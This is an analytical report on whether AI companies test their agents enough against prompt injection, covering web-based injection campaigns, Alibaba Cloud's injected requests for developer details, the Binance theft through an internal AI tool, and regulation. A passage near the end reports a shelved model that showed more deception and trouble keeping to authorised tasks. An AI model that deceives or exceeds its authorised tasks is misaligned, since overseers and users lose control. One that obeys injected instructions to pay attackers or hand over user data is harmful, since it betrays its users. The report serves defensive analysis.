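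The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had again shortened its testing times. According to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), eight people familiar with the matter said that testers had recently had just days to evaluate new models. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* says that testers had six months for GPT-4, and that sources attributed the change to OpenAI wanting to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI. Better automation could explain some of the reduction, but the people involved also described the tests as less thorough.

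In October 2026 David Robinson, who had led the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned and criticised the company in The Atlantic. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) reports Robinson's view that rushing from one launch to the next leaves too little room for care. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

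Evidence from other companies is thinner. In Cobalt's 2025 survey, 52% of security leaders reported pressure to put speed ahead of security. An e-commerce engineer interviewed for *Organization Matters* said that companies trying to catch up with the leaders treat security as a matter of avoiding mistakes and keeping users. The engineer's company did not want to be the least compliant with AI safety rules, but would "aim to be the second least", since regulators were unlikely to single it out.

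*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026) reviews research on a field broader than security testing, which includes fairness and ethics as well as safety. Nearly all the papers it covers mention a lack of organisational support, and many describe too little time, money and staff. In some of these papers, practitioners said that colleagues avoided the work because of these shortages.

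Together these accounts show that OpenAI shortened some safety tests, and people with inside knowledge blamed competition. They do not show that any company cut its tests for prompt injection to beat a rival, though that is a reasonable inference because a fixed launch date limits every kind of testing. ChatGPT Atlas had rivals at launch, but nobody has published evidence that OpenAI dropped security tests to release it sooner. The problem can also arise without commercial competition, as it did with OpenClaw, which began as one developer's free project.

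### The case that companies already spend enough

The largest developers test extensively. Microsoft has a permanent red team, Google pays outsiders for attacks on Gemini, and OpenAI says it has supported independent pre-release evaluations since GPT-4. Even the hurried GPT-4o tests cost hundreds of thousands of dollars for human evaluators alone.

The invented example helps explain why large companies would test more. If a supplier has five similar products that share a model and its defences, a $2 million programme that protects all of them equally well costs $0.4 million per product. The supplier saves $1.2 million on each, so it pays for the programme even though it bears only a fifth of any loss. A startup with one product would spend $2 million to save $1.2 million, so it doesn't pay for the programme. Large developers also have a reputation to protect across everything they sell. But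 companies rarely publish what they spend on testing particular products, so outsiders can't compare the spending with the losses it might prevent.

Early release can also be a way of testing. Outsiders found weaknesses in Atlas within days of its launch, and a company's own staff can't reproduce the variety of attacks that thousands of strangers will try. OpenAI calls its approach "iterative deployment", which The Express Tribune's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026) describes as releasing systems and strengthening the safeguards when problems emerge. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes Robinson's objection that this method "guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures grow as systems become more capable.

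Whether a company should release early and fix problems later depends on how much harm a failure would do. A supplier can fix an assistant that writes poor summaries after customers complain, but a later fix does not help a customer whose confidential contract has leaked. Companies can get many of the benefits of early release at less risk by starting with a small group of users or with accounts that contain no private data, or by paying outsiders to attack a copy of the application.

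The claim that companies spend too little also depends on how likely a large loss is. In the example, testing removes 60% of the risk of losing $100 million. If the initial risk were 1% instead of 10%, testing would reduce the expected loss by only $0.6 million, and spending $2 million would be a waste even for society. Testing breaks even at an initial risk of about 3.3%. Few companies know whether their product is above or below such a figure. In Cobalt's 2026 survey, one in five organisations said they had experienced a security incident involving a language model in the past year, and another 18% weren't sure whether they had.

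## What attacks and their costs have changed

Whether a company should spend more on testing depends on how often attackers strike and how much they take. Several security companies have now counted prompt injections outside the laboratory, but mostly as attempts, and they can seldom tell whether an attack worked. The largest known loss involving a company's own AI tool is the theft of about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in October 2026, which may not have involved prompt injection.

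### Injections found on the web

Check Point's *The data and trends shaping the 2026 AI threat landscape* reports that indirect prompt injections rose fivefold in three months. The text under that headline mentions a sharp increase in longer malicious payloads between March and May 2026, so the figure may cover only some kinds of injection. *Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised* (SmarterArticles, 2026), a blog post with no named author, reports that detections approached 1% of all prompts Check Point observed.

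Check Point sells security products and can count only what it flags in the traffic it sees. A detection means that suspicious text appeared, not that an agent obeyed it. False alarms alone probably don't explain the rise. If the flagged share of prompts grew from about 0.2% to 1%, false alarms made up at most about 0.2% of prompts in March, and an unchanged detector scanning similar traffic would produce about as many in May. But a more sensitive detector, or new customers who use more agents, could raise the count even if attackers' behavior stayed the same.

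Google's threat intelligence teams studied web pages instead of traffic, searching Common Crawl, a public archive of billions of pages, for known kinds of injection. *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web* (2026) quotes their conclusion that most of the injections came from individual site owners who seemed to be "running experiments or pranks". Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* gives the example of a page with instructions for agents to write like a bird. The malicious injections were meant to manipulate search results, keep agents away, steal access keys or destroy files. One was meant to delete everything on the user's machine, though Google thought it unlikely to succeed.

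The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. At that pace, a fivefold increase would take about 17 months. Google and Check Point are probably measuring different things, though attacks may instead have accelerated sharply in the spring. Google's search also could not cover emails or private documents, which attacks such as EchoLeak and ChatMate used to reach Copilot.

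*Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) describes two campaigns that the security company Zscaler examined closely. In the first, a site posed as documentation for a Python library and told coding agents to buy a $3 licence key by sending cryptocurrency to the attacker's wallet. In the second, a site impersonated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and told agents to treat it as the real DeBank site. The attackers had pushed both sites up the search rankings so that agents would find them.

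Zscaler then sent its own agent to the sites, running it on 26 models in turn. Four of them (15%) made the payment. Two models judged the false DeBank site legitimate, but none did when Zscaler also gave them the genuine site for comparison. The 15% figure is a poor estimate of the share of real visits that end in a payment, because it counts widely used and obscure models equally. Zscaler established that criminals had set these traps and that some models would fall for them, but it did not report the number of victims.

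A user who lets an agent spend small amounts without approval would probably never be asked to approve a $3 payment. A test plan that checks only for large unauthorised transfers would also miss it.

### Alibaba Cloud's prompts to its customers' agents

Alibaba Cloud, the Chinese cloud computing provider, sent instructions of this kind to its own customers' agents. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reports that a developer had been using the company's official command-line tool through an AI agent for about an hour when ordinary requests began to fail. Some error messages contained a long request, in English, for the agent to provide the computer's login name and internet address, the developer's email address, the location of the project's code, and the agent's task, instructions and tools.

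On 2 December 2026 Alibaba Cloud confirmed that it had sent the text, and called it a countermeasure against suspected automated abuse. The company said a high rate of requests had triggered it, and that it would use the details only for security and stop returning countermeasures as prompts. Its explanation is incomplete, because the developer later received the same text after a single request that carried the tool's identifier. The earlier heavy use may have caused his account or machine to be flagged.

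The developer could observe only his own connection. He checked that the replies came from a server with a valid Alibaba certificate, which makes a tampered copy of the tool an unlikely cause. The company's statement then ruled that out. Another forum user could not reproduce the behaviour. The developer sent nothing back, and there is no evidence that any other agent did. Alibaba Cloud has not said whether it received any data.

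Whatever the motive, this was an attempt at indirect prompt injection from a source that many developers would label as trusted. If a developer labels everything from the cloud provider's official tool that way, CaMeL and FIDES will let its text influence the agent. A valid certificate proves only who sent a reply, so it is a poor reason to let the agent follow instructions in it. It is safer to treat a supplier's replies as data, even when the customer pays that supplier to run all of its computers.

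### How the thieves reached Binance's wallets

The FBI and the US Secret Service blame the Binance theft on TraderTraitor, a North Korean hacking group, as Greig (2026), in *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft*, reported for The Record. North Korea denies it. Binance published its own initial findings on 3 November. Muncaster (2026), in *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist*, quotes them at length and calls the three employees involved Engineers A, B and C:

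1. In June, Engineer A clicked on a malicious advertisement and installed a tampered copy of Homebrew, a program that developers use to install other software. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and changed the credentials. By then the attackers had learned who worked on the exchange's wallets.
2. In September, someone posing as a project director contacted Engineer B, who was looking for a new job. After interviews with a fictitious company, B downloaded a coding assignment onto a work computer. It contained malware that the computer's security software did not recognise.
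3. On 20 October, the attackers used B's computer to reach an internal AI tool, and through it took over the computers of Engineers A and C. On A's machine they found a token that allowed them to deploy software on Binance's systems.
4. On 29 October, they logged on to C's computer, used A's credentials to deploy their own software and ran a malicious script.

*Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the script attacked the service that signs transactions for Binance's wallets. The first transfers drained 233 million units of the cryptocurrency XRP from five wallets in four minutes. *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $6.3 bil. attack* (The Korea Times, 2026), a Reuters story, reports that the last unauthorised transfer came nearly four hours later, because suspending withdrawals did not stop every kind of transfer and Binance had to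 devise new procedures for cancelling the attackers' permissions.

### What the AI tool contributed

The attackers used the tool to get from one engineer's computer to two others, an important step because they used both in the theft. They got into the company and moved the money by other means. Accounts of Binance's findings leave out what the tool was for, what it had permission to do on other people's computers, and how the attackers controlled it.

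They don't mention prompt injection either, and the attackers may not have needed it. Since they controlled B's computer, they could have given the tool orders as if they were B. They could also have stolen credentials the tool held or exploited an ordinary software flaw in it. Or they could have planted text for the tool to read while working for A or C, which would be indirect prompt injection. The published evidence doesn't show which of these happened. Binance may not know every detail, since its chief executive, Richard Teng, said the attackers destroyed their tools and traces as they went.

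If the attackers gave orders as B, even a model that ignored all text from strangers would have obeyed them, as Copilot did in the link attacks. A rule that the tool could not act on one employee's computer at another's request would have helped in either case. Binance says it has rebuilt the tool and its access controls. This is consistent with a permissions problem, but a company would probably rebuild any tool that intruders had used.

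Commentators disagree about how much AI had to do with the theft. *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding* (Landymore, 2026) attributes the whole theft to vibe coding, a term for having AI write one's software. This greatly overstates its role. The employee in June got the tampered copy of Homebrew while trying to install an AI coding tool, but any developer who wanted Homebrew could have clicked on the same advertisement. The June infection gave the attackers names and job descriptions, and Binance replaced the computer months before the theft.

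In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, says the only new element was the victim's internal AI tool, not the attacker's use of AI. The fake recruiter, the malicious file, the reused credentials and the overly broad deployment permission were all familiar, and in his view none of them required a model. Greig reports that the laundering, which moved funds to a new wallet every 25 seconds, looked to Tom Robinson of the tracing company Elliptic like ordinary automation with human oversight.

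Segal's account fits the evidence better, though it leaves open whether the theft would have failed without the tool. Attackers with nine days and access to an engineer's computer might well have found another way to reach the wallet team. The case shows that an internal assistant can connect one employee's machine to another's. A red team that tests such an assistant only with hostile emails and web pages will not learn what an intruder could do with it from an employee's computer.

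### Repair times

The published cases don't show that companies fix flaws fastest when attackers have already used them, as they would if harm drove repairs. This is partly because few of the cases have known victims.

| Product and flaw | Reported | Fixed | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw, stolen access token | January 2026 | 29 January 2026 | Under 24 hours |
| Google's code repository for Gemini CLI | 2025 | 2025 | Within four days |
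| Cline, agent that answered public issues | 1 January 2026 | Agent removed 9 February 2026 | 39 days |
| Meta Muse, theft of chats and credentials | After launch on 8 September 2026 | Before 20 November 2026 | At most 73 days |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot, EchoLeak | January 2025 | May 2025 | About four months |
| Copilot Personal, CoSnitch | December 2025 | August 2026 | About eight months |
| Grok, data leak | June 2026 | Still leaking in August 2026 | Over a month |

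SmarterArticles describes the Gemini CLI case, in which researchers at Aikido Security showed that a public bug report could make Google's own agent reveal access keys. OpenClaw's maintainers and Microsoft both acted without any known victims, but OpenClaw's repair took less than a day, while Microsoft's repair for CoSnitch took about eight months. Part of the difference must come from the work involved. Removing an agent or changing one setting is quicker than altering an assistant that millions of people use, and a large supplier also has to check that the repair breaks nothing else.

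Publicity seems to have mattered in at least one case, since Cline removed its agent only on the day Adnan Khan published his findings. One case can't show how common this is. The table also makes suppliers look quicker to fix flaws than they are, because researchers usually wait for a fix before they publish, so unrepaired flaws are less likely to appear. Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, is the exception.

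The time for Muse, Meta's personal agent, is an upper limit because the date of the report is not public. Muse works through accounts that the user connects to it, and it can make purchases. Its developers designed it assuming that an attacker might take over the agent. Each user's agent runs on a separate cloud machine and cannot reach the stored passwords. A monitoring program called Sentinel is supposed to check everything that leaves the machine.

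Researchers at the security firm NebuSec nevertheless built a web page that extracted a user's conversations and stored memories without any approval request. The Hacker News' *A Single Malicious Webpage Let Researchers Hijack Meta Muse* (2026) reports that they then combined a flaw in Muse's built-in browser with one in Linux, which gave them full control of that user's machine, including Sentinel and the stored credentials. They did not get into other users' machines, so the design limited the damage to one person, who could have lost everything Muse had access to. The attack was a laboratory demonstration, and NebuSec says Meta fixed every weakness before publication. Meta has not publicly confirmed the repairs.

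### Money, customers and insurance after a loss

Binance is the best example of how a company reacts when the loss is its own. It promised to cover all customers' losses. By 31 October, two days after the theft, it said it had restored 98% of the affected assets, according to EconoTimes' *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign* (2026). About $2.85 billion of the stolen money was frozen by 3 November, Constantin reports. That left roughly $3.5 billion unfrozen, and even the frozen money may not be returned.

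Customers also withdrew a net $4.72 billion in the first days after Binance reopened on 1 November, according to *FBI Says North Korea's TraderTraitor Hacked Binance* (Stone, 2026). Some of them would have withdrawn money anyway and had been waiting for the site to reopen, so the figure overstates the loss of confidence. It also can't be split between alarm at the theft and alarm at the AI tool, though the theft was surely the main concern.

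Binance then spent more on security. It rebuilt the AI tool, replaced devices, cancelled engineers' credentials, expanded its monitoring and announced a security research fund. Bulusu (2026) reports in *Binance taps Google’s Mandiant, others for security audit after $6.3bn breach* that by 24 November the company had hired three outside firms, including Mandiant, to review its procedures. The huge loss changed the company's priorities, but it had good reason to act earlier. It had already blocked 57 suspected North Korean attacks in 2026 before this one. According to Greig, the tracing company Chainalysis put the average reported loss per North Korean attack at $50 million in 2021 and $185 million in 2026.

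Binance expected to bear most of the loss and still left a powerful deployment token on an engineer's computer, which complicates the argument that companies underspend because the loss falls on others. Making suppliers pay for leaks would give them a stronger reason to test, but they still would not know which of their many internal connections an attacker will use.

Segal suggests a much cheaper measure: companies can announce in advance that they won't punish employees who report having run a suspicious file during a job interview. These employees have a personal reason to keep quiet, because reporting the file means admitting to the interview. He also advises companies to have unfamiliar code run only on a disposable virtual machine. He has no information that anyone at Binance kept quiet.

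Share prices provide little evidence about any of this. Binance is privately owned. Microsoft, Google and Meta are listed, but each sells so many products that it would be hard to separate investors' reaction to one repaired flaw with no known victims from their reaction to the day's other news.

Insurers began to react before the Binance theft. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to offer policies that exclude liabilities from AI. The requests do not themselves change any customer's policy, and they concern AI in general, including chatbots that give false information. If such exclusions spread, a company that deploys an agent will bear more of the loss from an attack and gain more from testing. But a small company might go bankrupt after a serious leak, leaving its customers with the loss. Insurers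 would probably encourage testing more by requiring test results before setting a price than by refusing to cover AI.

### A release delayed by test results

Companies sometimes give up revenue because of a test. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it after it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developer intends. Reuters reported the decision in September, citing the Wall Street Journal, which said the model showed more deception and had more trouble keeping to authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

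This shows that a developer under heavy competitive pressure can let a poor result stop a launch, which is what critics of the hurried GPT-4o tests wanted. No attack or customer loss prompted the decision. An agent that goes beyond its authorised tasks is also a security problem for its user, whether or not an attacker caused it. But there is no published case of a large developer cancelling a release because its agent was too easy to hijack by prompt injection.

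### Legal duties and voluntary audits

Rules can require companies to test even if they have not yet suffered a loss. Most of the relevant duties are in European Union law, and several do not apply yet.

| Measure | What it requires | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act, reporting | Makers of digital products report flaws that attackers are exploiting, and severe security incidents | Binding since 11 September 2026 |
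| Cyber Resilience Act, product security | Makers test products regularly and repair flaws | Binding from 11 December 2027 |
| AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | Developers carry out adversarial testing and report serious incidents | Binding since 2 August 2025 |
| AI Act, Article 15 | High-risk AI systems resist attempts to manipulate them | Postponed to 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products |
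| White House accord | Six companies form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026 | Voluntary promise |

The reporting duty requires a manufacturer to send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw, and a fuller notification within 72 hours. EchoLeak, SearchLeak and ReLeak would not have triggered it even if it had applied to them, because only researchers are known to have used those flaws. The duty could still improve the public record over time, because the authorities will hear of real attacks that manufacturers might otherwise have kept secret.

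Article 15 of the AI Act comes closest to a legal requirement to resist prompt injection. It requires high-risk systems to withstand attempts by outsiders to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting their weaknesses. High-risk systems include those that help to choose job applicants, so the article would cover the CV-scoring tool in David C's example, but it usually wouldn't cover an ordinary email assistant. The article sets no maximum attack success rate, and since no known model resists every injection, regulators and courts will have to decide how much resistance is enough.

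In the United States, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have promised to undergo outside audits under an accord signed with President Trump in September, Reuters reported in December 2026. Microsoft, whose Copilot accounts for many of the best-documented leaks, is not among them. The companies have until 31 December to hire their auditors, but the minimum standards for internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the first auditors will start before anyone has settled what they should check. An audit of internal controls could confirm that a company has a red team and follows its own procedures, but still not measure how often an attacker who adapts to the defences can take over the company's agent.
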